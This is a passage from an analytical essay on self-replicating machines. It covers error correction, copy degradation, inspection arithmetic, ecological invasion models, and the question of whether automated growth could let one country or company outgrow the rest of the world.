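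A new machine can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of its instructions, and compare it with the checksum of a master copy. If the two differ, the machine copies the instructions again. Checking against the master rather than the parent stops small errors from building up over generations.

The checking hardware can fail too. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) showed how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If a yes-or-no signal passes through 100 relays in a row, and each relay reverses it 1 per cent of the time, the signal comes out wrong 43 per cent of the time, little better than chance. If each stage instead has three such relays, and each relay passes on the majority of the three signals it receives, the majority at the last stage is wrong only 3 per cent of the time.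 With five relays per stage, it is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

Redundancy works only if the parts are fairly reliable. Von Neumann found that three-way voting fails if each part errs more than one time in six. It also fails if one cause, such as a power surge, makes all the parts err together.

### Variants that lose the check

A machine might lose its checking system through a fault and pass that fault on to its copies. Skipping the check could save time, but if it shortened each cycle by 2 per cent, the variant would take about 50 cycles to double its numbers relative to the others. Meanwhile, it would collect errors at the uncorrected rate. If one bit in a million were copied wrongly, each copy of the NASA factory's instructions would have about 272,000 new wrong bits, so the variant's descendants would soon stop working.

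More accurate hardware makes an unchecked variant more likely to survive. At one error in a trillion bits, about three-quarters of unchecked copies would have no errors, and many of the others would still work. Selection would then favour the variants that copied themselves fastest, whether or not they were still useful to their owner. Freitas and Merkle consider very small replicators riskier in this respect, because they might reproduce up to a million times faster and so produce far more variants. They add that this matters only if the design lets altered machines work. A designer could guard against this by, for example, encrypting the instructions so that one changed bit scrambles many others.

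Ellery proposes error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations, similar to the limit on divisions in many animal cells. A limit of 40 doublings would still let one machine become about a trillion. The generation counter would need as much protection as the rest of the instructions, since a variant that lost it could keep multiplying. Ellery also argues that if some variants began to prey on others, the numbers of both would rise and fall rather than drop to zero. This suggests that the machines would survive, but their owner might lose control of them.

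### Kowald's argument about worn-down copies

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating space probes could deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in their instructions. A slightly inaccurate machine makes slightly worse parts, which go into a machine that makes parts worse still. The argument comes from research on ribosomes, which make the proteins for new ribosomes. In models of that process, the error rate either settles at a stable level or rises until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells normally stay in the stable range.

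Kowald's model for probes assumes that each generation keeps 95 per cent of its parent's ability to function. After n generations, the remaining ability is S = 0.95^n, and the time to make a copy is

T = 425 / (S − 0.1) years

The first copy takes 500 years, the twentieth about 1,640 and the fortieth about 14,900. After 45 generations S falls below 0.1 and copying stops. If the stars are five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years from home.

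In the same model, if a factory takes one year to make its first copy and each generation builds only the next, 20 generations would take 38 years instead of 20. The slowdown would be smaller if the older, better machines kept building too. The 5 per cent loss is assumed rather than measured, and the model includes no way to restore lost accuracy.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids this decline but doubts that they would want to. Higher accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows copying. Builders who live at most a few thousand years would care more about quick results from nearby stars than about probes that still work after hundreds of generations. This reasoning applies less well to a factory that doubles every year, since its owner would live to see the fortieth generation and would lose money if that generation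 failed.

Ellery replies that error-correcting codes protect the instructions and that precise measurement and calibration can keep manufacturing accurate. Because Kowald assumes that the instructions stay perfect, only calibration addresses the problem Kowald raises, and only if the machines have a standard that does not deteriorate along with them.

### Making tools more accurate than their makers

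Suppose a machine's parts are off by e micrometres. Its copy inherits a fraction k of that error and adds c micrometres of its own:

new error = k × e + c

If k is less than 1, the error settles at c/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 and c = 1 micrometre, the error never exceeds two micrometres in a lineage that starts below that. With k = 1, the error grows by one micrometre per generation until the machines stop working. A self-replicating system therefore needs manufacturing methods that remove some of the inherited error.

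Toolmakers have used such methods for about two centuries. To make a flat metal plate without a flat plate to copy, they make three rough plates, A, B and C. They press the plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots where they touch. Two plates alone could end up as a dome and a matching hollow. But if B and C both fit a hollow A, they are both domed and cannot fit each other. If a, b and c are the heights of the plates' bulges, a perfect fit requires

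a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

and the only solution is that all three are zero. The accuracy comes from the comparison, so the scraping tool does not have to be flat.

Similar checks work for other shapes. The angles around a circle must add up to 360 degrees, so a toolmaker can find the errors in a dial by comparing its divisions with one another. A machine can measure lengths against the wavelength of light from a stabilised laser, which does not wear out. Every generation could then calibrate its gauges against the same standard instead of its parent's gauges. RepRap's makers used a simpler method, adjusting the second printer with callipers.

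### Yield, inspection and repair

Random defects matter even if accuracy never declines. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being defective, and any defect makes the machine useless. The chance of a faultless machine is

0.9999^10,000 = 0.37

If each machine takes one replication time to make each copy and scraps the faulty ones, the number of working machines grows by a factor of 1.37 per cycle. Doubling then takes 0.693/ln 1.37, or about 2.2 replication times instead of one.

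| Chance of a defect per part | Faultless machines | Doubling time, in replication times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 per cent | 1.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 per cent | 1.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 per cent | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 per cent | about 15,000 |

In the last row, the machines would wear out long before they doubled. The same arithmetic applies to assembly, with joints in place of parts.

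Inspection prevents most of this loss. If it catches 99 per cent of bad parts before assembly, a defect rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to 1 in 100,000, and the doubling time falls from 15,000 replication times to 1.08. The factory has to make 0.1 per cent more parts and inspect them. If inspection takes 5 per cent as much work as building the machine, the doubling time rises to about 1.13.

Testing in stages also reduces waste. At a defect rate of 1 in 10,000, a module of 100 parts has no defects 99 per cent of the time. A factory that tests each module and scraps the bad ones wastes about 1 per cent of its work, whereas one that tests only finished machines wastes 63 per cent. The factory could also repair finished machines, which have only one bad part on average at this defect rate. If finding and replacing that part takes 2 per cent of the work of building a machine, doubling takes 1.02 replication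 times.

Detecting faults helps in assembly too. The MIT robot failed in 7.1 per cent of its steps. If it could detect each failed step and safely repeat it, it would need only about 8 per cent more steps.

These calculations assume that defects are independent and that inspection finds them. A gauge that has drifted may pass a whole batch of bad parts, and some faults appear only after weeks of use. The inspection equipment also needs copying, calibration and repair.

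### When errors stop growth

One can combine these effects in a single growth rate:

r = r0 × y / (1 + c) − d

Here r0 is the growth rate without errors or breakdowns, y is the share of finished copies that work, c is the work of checking and repair as a fraction of the work of building, and d is the rate at which machines fail. If a system would otherwise double every year, r0 is 0.693. When 95 per cent of its copies work and checking and repair add 10 per cent to the work, the doubling time rises to 14 months. If machines also fail at a rate of 0.2 per year, it rises to 21 months. Growth would stop only if fewer than about a third of the copies worked.

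Errors therefore slow growth in a system that can check its work, but they stop it only if working machines fail faster than new ones replace them. Bacteria have avoided that outcome for billions of years. People have made industrial tools more accurate over many generations, but they did much of the inspecting, calibrating and repairing themselves. Nobody has measured how much of this work an unattended factory would need. If it took as much work as building the machines, the system would take twice as long to double, even if every copy worked.

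## Field records of invasions and blooms, and the mathematics of spread

Even if nearly every copy works, a population stops growing when it runs out of supplies or room. Animals and plants that arrived in new places show how this happens over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, a scale no self-copying machine has reached.

### Growth on a fixed supply

Ecologists usually describe growth towards a limit with the logistic law:

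dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here K is the largest population that the supply can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches half of K, each member adds new ones at half the original rate, and at K growth stops.

Suppose a region has enough power for 1,000 factories, and their number doubles every year when power is plentiful. Under the logistic law, growing from 10 factories to 20 takes just over a year, and growing from 250 to 500 takes 1.6 years. Growing from 500 to 990 takes 6.6 years, as long as growing from 10 to 500, and the number never quite reaches 1,000. The law suits a supply that renews itself steadily, such as sunlight. A population that draws on a stockpile can instead grow quickly until the stock is nearly gone and then collapse.

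Gause (1934), in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested the law on small laboratory cultures of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Its numbers rose quickly, then levelled off because the food supply was fixed. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, compared two species of *Paramecium* that shared a culture. One multiplied faster, but the other tolerated waste products better, so the advantage could change as the culture filled up. Likewise, the machine design that grows fastest from a seed may do worse on a crowded site, where it must cope with heat and mining waste.

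### How fast a front moves

The logistic law ignores distance. In open country a population also spreads, and in 1937 Ronald Fisher and a group led by Andrey Kolmogorov independently worked out how fast. If members move at random, the edge of the population advances at a constant speed

v = 2 × √(r × D)

where D measures how far they wander. After a time t, their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the starting point is √(4Dt).

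The formula follows from combining random movement with growth. Random movement alone spreads a population that starts at one point into a bell curve, whose density at distance x is roughly proportional to e^(−x²/4Dt). Growth multiplies this density by e^(rt). The density stays about the same where the two exponents cancel, so rt = x²/4Dt, which gives x = 2√(rD) × t. Crowding in the middle does not slow the front, because the few members at the edge still have room to multiply.

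With r = 0.7 per year and a typical movement of 12 kilometres in a year, D is 36 square kilometres per year and the front advances 10 kilometres a year. Doubling r would increase the front's speed by only 41 per cent, while doubling the distance moved would double it.

An old puzzle about oak trees shows how much distance matters. The botanist Clement Reid noted in 1899 that oaks had moved about 600 miles north through Britain since the last ice age, which should have taken them about a million years if they merely dropped their acorns. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, worked out how far the acorns must have travelled. He allowed at most 300 generations and gave each oak up to nine million surviving offspring, far more than any real tree has. The oaks could then have covered at most

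300 × √ln(9,000,000) = 1,200

times the typical distance between parent and offspring. That distance therefore had to be at least half a mile. Skellam concluded that animals such as rooks had carried the acorns, unless some oaks had survived the ice in sheltered valleys. If each tree had nine surviving offspring instead of nine million, the front would still move 37 per cent as fast.

### When the edge becomes the limit

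Suppose that factories fill a disc of land of radius R, and that new ones can go up only at its edge, which advances at speed v. The area πR² then grows by 2πRv per year. As a fraction of the area already occupied, that is

2πRv / πR² = 2v/R

While the disc is small, this rate is more than r, so the edge can keep up with the factories' own growth. Once R passes 2v/r, growth becomes surface-limited. For r = 0.7 per year and v = 10 kilometres per year, this happens at a radius of 20/0.7, or about 29 kilometres, when the disc is about the size of Luxembourg.

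Up to that point the occupied area doubles about once a year. After it, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last.

| Doubling after the crossover | Radius reached | Time for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 km | 1.2 years |
| Second | 57 km | 1.7 years |
| Third | 81 km | 2.4 years |
| Fifth | 162 km | 4.7 years |
| Tenth | 914 km | 27 years |

The ten doublings take 89 years, compared with about ten if growth had stayed exponential. In the long run, the area grows with the square of time. Small systems are far from this limit. For example, the circular NASA lunar factory could double its area by moving its rim outward 25 metres.

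### Muskrats

Five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 provided the classic test of this theory. Skellam measured the area of their range in successive years and plotted its square root against time. The points lay close to a straight line, as they should if the front moves at a steady speed.

Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, compares predicted and observed speeds of spread. Estimates of the growth rate r range from 0.2 to 1.1 per year and estimates of the diffusion coefficient D from 51 to 230 square kilometres per year, which gives predicted speeds of 6.4 to 31.8 kilometres a year. Observed speeds ranged from 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres a year. Sharov considers this a good match, but the test is loose. The predictions vary by a factor of five, and the slowest front moved at a seventh of the lowest predicted speed.

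These figures put the crossover radius at about 60 kilometres, so the muskrats' growth was surface-limited for most of the invasion. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* that muskrats invaded the entire continent in less than three decades. They could not have done so on foot, because even at the highest observed speed they would have spread only about 760 kilometres from Prague in 30 years, less than half the distance to Madrid.

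### Rabbits

Australia's rabbits spread much faster. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* traces the invasion to 24 rabbits shipped from England in 1859, and says they crossed the continent within 50 years at 100 kilometres a year. That speed can't have been the average, because it would have carried them 5,000 kilometres, about 1,000 more than the width of Australia.

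By 1930 there were an estimated three billion rabbits, according to *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus*. The original population of 24 had doubled 27 times in about 70 years, or once every 2.6 years. Rabbits can raise several litters a year, so lack of food and space probably slowed their growth for much of that time.

Long fences failed to stop the rabbits. A disease eventually spread widely among them, but only after 90 years. Researchers had released the myxoma virus in earlier trials, but *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that these took place in very dry country without the mosquitoes that spread it. From December 1950 the virus spread across much of southeastern Australia in a single summer. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that rabbits became more resistant, slowly for a decade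 and then rapidly from the late 1960s. Highly resistant populations were common after 1975.

The speed of the rabbit invasion in New Zealand depended on the land. People released wild rabbits there in the late 1850s. According to *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, rabbits had occupied all the suitable open country in the South Island by 1900. The North Island is smaller but was mostly forest, and rabbits did not fill most of the suitable land there until 1948, because farmers first had to turn the forest into pasture. A factory system that needs level ground, roads and power lines could face the same delay, although it might be able to prepare the land itself.

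A small, isolated population is easier to remove, but removal can still take years. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* describes how people brought cats to small, remote Marion Island in 1949 to catch mice. By 1975 there were more than 2,000. A virus released in 1977 reduced them to about 600 within five years, and trappers and hunters removed the rest by 1991, 14 years after the virus was released.

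### Cane toads

The cane toad invasion of Australia has sped up over time, which the basic theory does not predict. In 1935 sugar growers imported 101 toads from Hawaii to control beetles and released thousands of their offspring in Queensland (*Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* gives the count). Over the next 80 years the toads occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*.

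Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021) report in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* that the toads' northwestern front advanced by less than 15 kilometres a year at first and later by more than 50. They combined 44 studies that radio-tracked 650 toads. Toads in long-settled areas moved about 20 metres a day, while those at the northwestern front moved about 200. In every generation, only the toads that travelled farthest reached the new edge, where they bred with one another and passed on their tendency to travel.

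Random wandering can't account for this speed. If toads moved 200 metres each night in a random direction, D would be about 3.7 square kilometres per year, and a population with r = 1 per year would advance by less than four kilometres a year. Toads at the front advance much faster because they tend to keep the same direction from night to night. Machines could also head straight for a chosen site, so the formula for v does not set an upper limit on their speed.

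The southern front has moved less than ten kilometres a year. Cold nights seem to hold it back, and it advanced faster in unusually warm decades. The northwestern front has had enough suitable land ahead of it to spread for decades, and Du and colleagues describe it as still advancing.

### The Atlantic sargassum belt

Sargassum is a floating brown seaweed. Because currents carry it apart as it grows, pieces throughout a bloom can keep growing, not just those at the edge. Wang, Hu and colleagues tracked it with satellite images in *The great Atlantic Sargassum belt*. Before 2011 there was little sargassum in the central Atlantic. A huge bloom appeared that year, and a belt has formed almost every summer since. In June 2018 the belt was 8,850 kilometres long and contained more than 20 million tonnes.

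The University of South Florida publishes monthly estimates of the total in *Outlook of 2025 Sargassum blooms* (2025) and *Outlook of 2026 Sargassum blooms* (2026). The table covers the most recent season.

| Bulletin for | Sargassum (million tonnes) | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.7 | – |
| December 2025 | 7.1 | Doubled about every 2 weeks |
| February 2026 | 13.6 | Doubled about every 9 weeks |
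| April 2026 | 28.7 | Doubled about every 8 weeks |
| June 2026 | 33.6 | Rising at a rate that would double it in 9 months |
| July 2026 | 25.5 | Fell by 24 per cent |
| August 2026 | 12.5 | Fell by 51 per cent |

In early winter the seaweed grew about as fast as it can. *Microbial community dynamics mediate rapid biomass loss and phosphorus recycling* (Velázquez-Ochoa, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives average growth rates of 0.04 to 0.06 per day, or a doubling time of 12 to 17 days. The belt grew at that rate for about two doublings. In April the university thought 2026 would probably set a record. If the belt had kept growing as it did from February to April, it would have reached about 61 million tonnes in June. Instead it peaked at 33.6 million tonnes, about 10 per cent below the June 2025 level. However, NASA's *Sizing Up the Sargassum Belt* (2026) reports all-time highs in the Caribbean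 and the Gulf of Mexico.

Seaweed covers only about 0.4 per cent of the water even in the areas marked as densest on the university's maps, so the bloom did not stop growing for lack of room. Wang and colleagues point to nutrients and temperature, since a larger bloom needs more nutrients and warm water suppresses growth. They think the nutrients come from the Amazon and from deep water that rises off West Africa.

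The later study *Equatorial upwelling of phosphorus drives Atlantic N2 fixation and Sargassum blooms* (Montagna, 2025) attributes most of the variation since 2011 to phosphorus from deep water near the equator. *The driver of Sargassum blooms in the Atlantic Ocean*, from the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, explains that bacteria living on the seaweed take nitrogen from the air. Sargassum can therefore thrive where nitrogen is scarce, as long as there is enough phosphorus. The two accounts disagree about where the nutrients come from, but in both, the nutrient supply strongly affects how large the bloom gets.

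Once growth stops, the belt shrinks quickly. Velázquez-Ochoa and colleagues found that dead sargassum loses half its mass in 16 days. A factory system that ran short of an input would keep most of its machines for years, so it would be more likely to level off than to collapse.

The belt also grows far more slowly from year to year than within a season. It rose from over 20 million tonnes in June 2018 to a record 38 million in July 2025, less than one doubling in seven years. A growth rate measured only between November and December would greatly overestimate the long-term rate.

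### Long-distance jumps

A population can escape the surface limit by starting new colonies far from the old ones. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease did this after it got out of a research station on Wardang Island, off South Australia, in September 1995. According to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, it had reached two places more than 300 kilometres away by 22 October, probably carried by flies, but it did not reach Port Augusta, only 230 kilometres away, until about 6 November.

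People make longer jumps possible. In the 1980s zebra mussels crossed the Atlantic in ships' ballast water, and within a few years they were in all five Great Lakes. A newer strain of the rabbit disease may have travelled from Europe to Australia on airline passengers' clothing or shoes, according to *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus*. Ocean currents can also carry organisms long distances. *Tracing the origin of tropical North Atlantic Sargassum blooms to West Africa* uses a model of drifting seaweed to trace the 2011 bloom to the African coast, though Wang and colleagues had found only a weak connection with West Africa and thought most of the growth was local.

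For the factories in the earlier example, jumps would keep growth exponential. When a disc reaches a radius of 29 kilometres, its factories could start building seeds for other sites. Each new disc would grow at the full rate until it reached the same size. The world's land has room for about 58,000 such discs, so the surface limit need not slow growth until the good sites run out.

A small colony can die out, for example because of inbreeding, even where a large one would thrive. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. Du and colleagues cite a study of 1,466 bird introductions, of which 51 per cent failed. People brought rabbits to mainland Australia at least 90 times between 1788 and 1859 without starting an invasion. According to the Cambridge account, this was partly because those animals lacked the traits of wild rabbits.

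In the mathematical model that Du and colleagues propose, a species always spreads successfully, however few members it starts with, if it keeps its density at the edge of its range above a certain threshold, even if it has to retreat to do so. A machine seed has a similar threshold, set by closure. If it lacks one necessary machine, sending out ten more incomplete seeds will not help, but keeping them close enough to share equipment might.

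### Shipping seeds by sea or air

A cargo ship travelling at 35 kilometres an hour covers 10,000 kilometres in 12 days. A cargo aircraft takes about 12 hours and can carry around 100 tonnes, the mass of the NASA seed. Over that distance the aircraft burns roughly its cargo's weight in fuel, or about 40 MJ per kilogram of cargo, compared with about 1 MJ for a ship. If a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ to build, air freight adds 40 per cent to the energy needed and sea freight adds 1 per cent.

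Time spent in transit slows growth in the same way as a construction delay. If every new machine spends a time L travelling before it starts work, the growth rate falls from r0 to the solution of

r = r0 × e^(−r × L)

The table assumes three days by air and 45 days by sea, including loading, unloading and the journey to the final site.

| Doubling time without transport | Everything goes by air | Everything goes by sea |
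|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 367 days | 395 days |
| 30 days | 32 days | 54 days |
| 7 days | 8.9 days | 25 days |

Slow ships hardly affect the growth of an industry that doubles every year, so the cheaper option is clearly better. But sea freight would more than triple the doubling time of an industry that doubles every week, which is why transport also matters so much in Binder's fast-growing solar design.

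The system can avoid most of this delay by shipping only a few seeds and building everything else on site. If one new machine in ten goes by sea and the rest start work where they are, the doubling time rises only from 7 days to 7.8. This works only if each site can make nearly all its own parts. A system that makes its chips in one place and its motors in another has to keep moving parts between them, so its ships, ports and aircraft have to multiply as fast as the rest of the system.

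### How far the comparison with machines goes

The geometry of muskrat spread also applies to machines, so any system that can build only at its edge will eventually grow with the square of time. The sargassum record applies well to machines too, since it shows a population that stopped growing when conditions changed, even though it had plenty of room.

But unlike rabbits, old factories in the middle of the range can supply new ones at the edge with steel, parts and whole machines. The edge speed of 10 kilometres a year therefore looks very low for an industry with roads, since a lorry covers that distance in minutes. The surface limit is more likely to matter for systems without good transport, such as an early lunar factory or very small machines spreading through soil.

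Machines can also change faster than organisms. Cane toads took decades to become better travellers, and they could do so only as the toads that happened to reach the front survived and bred. An engineer can redesign a machine and send the new design to every factory at once. A planner can also survey sites and stockpile scarce materials in advance.

Machines, however, need many more inputs than rabbits do. A rabbit can live on grass and water and makes everything else it needs in its body. Even the NASA team's reduced list for a lunar factory had 18 elements, and the factory had to turn them into thousands of different parts in the right proportions. A continent with food for rabbits almost everywhere may have only a few sites for a factory with good ore, water and power close together. Shipping can connect those sites, but a system that depends on a few ports and mines would be easier to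 block than rabbits were to fence out.

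## Counting the doublings from a seed factory to world scale

A 100-tonne seed is tiny beside the 1.1 trillion tonnes or so of things that people have made and still use, most of it concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. To match that mass, the seed would have to grow 11 billion-fold, which takes

log2(1.1 × 10^12 / 100) = 33.4 doublings

Measured by power, growing from the NASA lunar factory's 1.7 megawatts (MW) to the 20 terawatts (TW) that people use now takes 23.5 doublings. This is fewer than the count by mass because the factory is nearly all working machinery and uses 17 kilowatts per tonne, while people use about 18 watts per tonne of everything they have built, including roads and houses.

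If the system still used 17 kilowatts per tonne when it reached 1.1 trillion tonnes, it would need about 19,000 TW, three times what Binder's solar film could deliver from all the world's land. Power is therefore a better measure of when the machines would rival the world's industry.

Seed size changes the number of doublings only modestly. A 50-kilogram Autofac would need 11 more doublings than a 100-tonne seed. A seed of ten million tonnes would need only 17 doublings to match all human-made mass. Full closure might require a seed that large, since a single machine for printing advanced chips can weigh 180 tons.

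| Doubling time | To the world's power use | To all human-made mass | What the doubling time rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 700 years | 1,000 years | Built technology: recent growth of national economies, with people doing the work |
| 1 year | 23.5 years | 33 years | Calculation from existing industries, assuming that machines can do all the work |
| 1 month | 2 years | 2.8 years | Speculation |
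| 10 days | 8 months | 11 months | Calculation for an energy system that nobody has built |
| 1,000 seconds | 6.5 hours | 9.3 hours | Speculation |

The 30-year figure comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. For the yearly figure, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* says that its growth rate applies both to an economy built from scratch and to one that grows out of today's. But the calculation assumes an economy that copies the products of 398 industries, and nobody knows how to fit those into 100 tonnes.

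The Autofac supports the monthly row, but that machine would import its chips and castings. Fast-breeding animals also offer some support, though Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, call fruit-fly growth weak evidence on its own. They want engineers to work out what abundant AI labour could build, and the only public attempt they could think of is Binder's solar design. The ten-day row comes from that design, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, the payback time of every other sector also limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

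The 1,000-second doubling time is Drexler's estimate for a molecular assembler. Drexler, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, adds that the descendants of a single assembler would weigh a ton in less than a day. At that rate, after 105 doublings, or 29 hours, they would outweigh everything people have made. But Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, compared the make-up of proposed nanomachines with that of living matter and found that waiting for enough sulphur could multiply the replication time by up to 41. At a factor of 41, the 9.3 hours in the table would become 16 days.

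### When the rest of the world grows too

These times assume that the rest of the world stands still. Suppose instead that it starts 2^n times as large as the seed and also grows. After t years, the seed has doubled t/Ts times and the world t/Tw times, where Ts and Tw are their doubling times. They are equal when

t/Ts = n + t/Tw

so the time to parity is

t = n / (1/Ts − 1/Tw)

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that an automated economy with adapted production methods would double every four to eight months, so half a year is a reasonable middle value for Ts. Starting 33 doublings behind a world that doubles every 25 years, the seed factory would reach parity in 33/(2 − 0.04), or about 17 years. If the world also automates and doubles every year, parity would take 33/(2 − 1), or 33 years.

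| Seed's doubling time | World doubles every 25 years | World doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 years | never |
| 6 months | 17 years | 33 years |
| 1 month | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| 10 days | 11 months | 11 months |

The 33-year result is physically impossible, because after 33 yearly doublings the world's human-made mass would be 1.6 times the mass of the Earth. A seed that grows twice as fast as an automated world would therefore never catch up on this planet. If the rest of the world shortened its doubling time to seven months, the formula would give 115 years.

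A small seed factory can outgrow the rest of the world if it doubles many times faster than everyone else, or if it grows at an ordinary industrial pace while everyone else fails to automate for well over a decade. If it doubles in a month or less, what the rest of the world does hardly matters, but the rows with those doubling times have the weakest evidence.

### A large economy that automates first

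A country that already has a large share of world output needs far fewer doublings. The United States produces about a quarter of the total. If output elsewhere stayed constant, it would outproduce everyone else combined once its output had tripled, which takes 1.6 doublings. It would reach 90 per cent of the world total after 4.8 doublings and 99 per cent after 8.2.

If a rival follows the same path L years later, both economies end up growing at the same rate, and the leader stays ahead by a constant ratio:

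ratio = 2^(L/T)

A lead of two doubling times thus means four times the output, as in Binder's example of a two-year head start with yearly doubling. The same head start would give a 16-fold lead if doubling took six months, or a twofold lead if it took two years.

The full ratio takes years to appear, because the economy first has to build up the industries that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models an economy whose plants run day and night. Its energy output reaches twice its starting level after 2.4 years, four times after 3.8 and eight times after 4.9. A rival two years behind would start before the leader's output had doubled. When the leader reached eight times its starting level, the rival would be at about 2.6 times, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of three rather than four.

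Growth also depends on how much a country saves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that authoritarian countries could reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules, which could shift power, "perhaps decisively", away from democracies. By the rough estimates in Part 2, which here assume no construction delays, energy output doubles in 3.8 years if a country saves 30 per cent of its output and in 2.6 years if it saves 50 per cent. Saving more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the machinery industries can't expand any faster. A country saving 50 per cent would therefore complete its first doubling a little over a year sooner than one saving 30 per cent, but at that point it would still be behind a rival that had automated two years earlier.

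A company would start in between. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and then has nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in time. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, estimating a doubling time of about a year just after machines can do all human work, but later added a note to the post calling it more plausible if AI has by then improved far beyond that level. At one doubling a year, the company would need about nine years of uninterrupted growth.

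### Could growth alone be decisive?

A decisive capability is one that would by itself let its holder prevail over a technologically equipped world. Davidson thinks growth could provide one without the holder attacking other countries or breaching international norms. The argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a country eight times the size of another stays eight times as large. Davidson's Forethought post instead uses the formula

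Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is now proportional to output. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01 per year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, a ratio of six. After 49 years they are 100 and 2, a ratio of about 50. A year later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it must break down before then, but by that point the smaller country hardly counts.

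Davidson expects growth of this kind because output could fund more machine workers, which would produce more output and also improve technology. Growth of this kind depends on that improvement. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so twice as many factories make twice as many new factories. Growth is then exponential, and a large country keeps its share of world output but doesn't increase it. A leader that only copied its machines would therefore have a head start, but its share would grow by itself only if the machines also improved.

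Trade raises the share of world output that a country needs at the start to outgrow the rest. If the rest of the world trades freely, it acts as one economy with 75 per cent of output and outgrows a United States that acts alone with 25 per cent. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Davidson also notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A country that starts with a quarter of world output can't increase its share eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would bring its share to 73 per cent.

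#### Imitation

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. Chips and robots are even harder to protect from copying, because a buyer can take them apart.

Commercial pressure would spread the technology even without theft. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services there. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots with German machines, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop such sales, and that this effort would make the country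 poorer in the short run. A bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips, or a small group that had seized power, might make that effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a sizeable head start could then outgrow the rest of the world. An end to leaks is plausible for research inside a data centre, but less so for factories, whose products leave the site. A self-replicating system is also unusually valuable to copy, because anyone who obtained a complete working seed would have both the design and the means of production. With a doubling time of six months, a rival who obtained a seed a year late would be behind by a factor of four.

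#### Dependence on trade

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips come from a chain of firms in many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

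This treats output as a single quantity, as if a threefold loss would leave a third as much of everything. But a country that lost its only source of chip-printing machines could make chips only with its existing machines until it recreated the supplier, and the shortage would delay production of every machine that needs a chip. The threefold loss is also an illustration, not an estimate. The reply works best for a bloc that contains the main suppliers, and worst for a lone country or company.

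A bloc has a different weakness, which is that it could split again. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government can prevent its own regions from breaking away. The second answer is stronger, since an alliance cannot prevent its members from leaving.

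#### Vulnerability and usable force

A self-replicating system is weak for most of its growth. Seven doublings before parity with the rest of the world's output, it produces less than 1 per cent as much as everyone else. If it devoted all of that output to weapons, everyone else could match it with 1 per cent of their own. If they committed 40 per cent, as the United States did at its wartime peak, the system could not match them until about 1.3 doublings before parity, even if it made nothing but weapons.

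Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, although he expects a government to have strong security reasons to step in against a company. The commenter who thinks a small nation could win also assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo. These exceptions are large because they exclude what threatened countries would be most likely to do.

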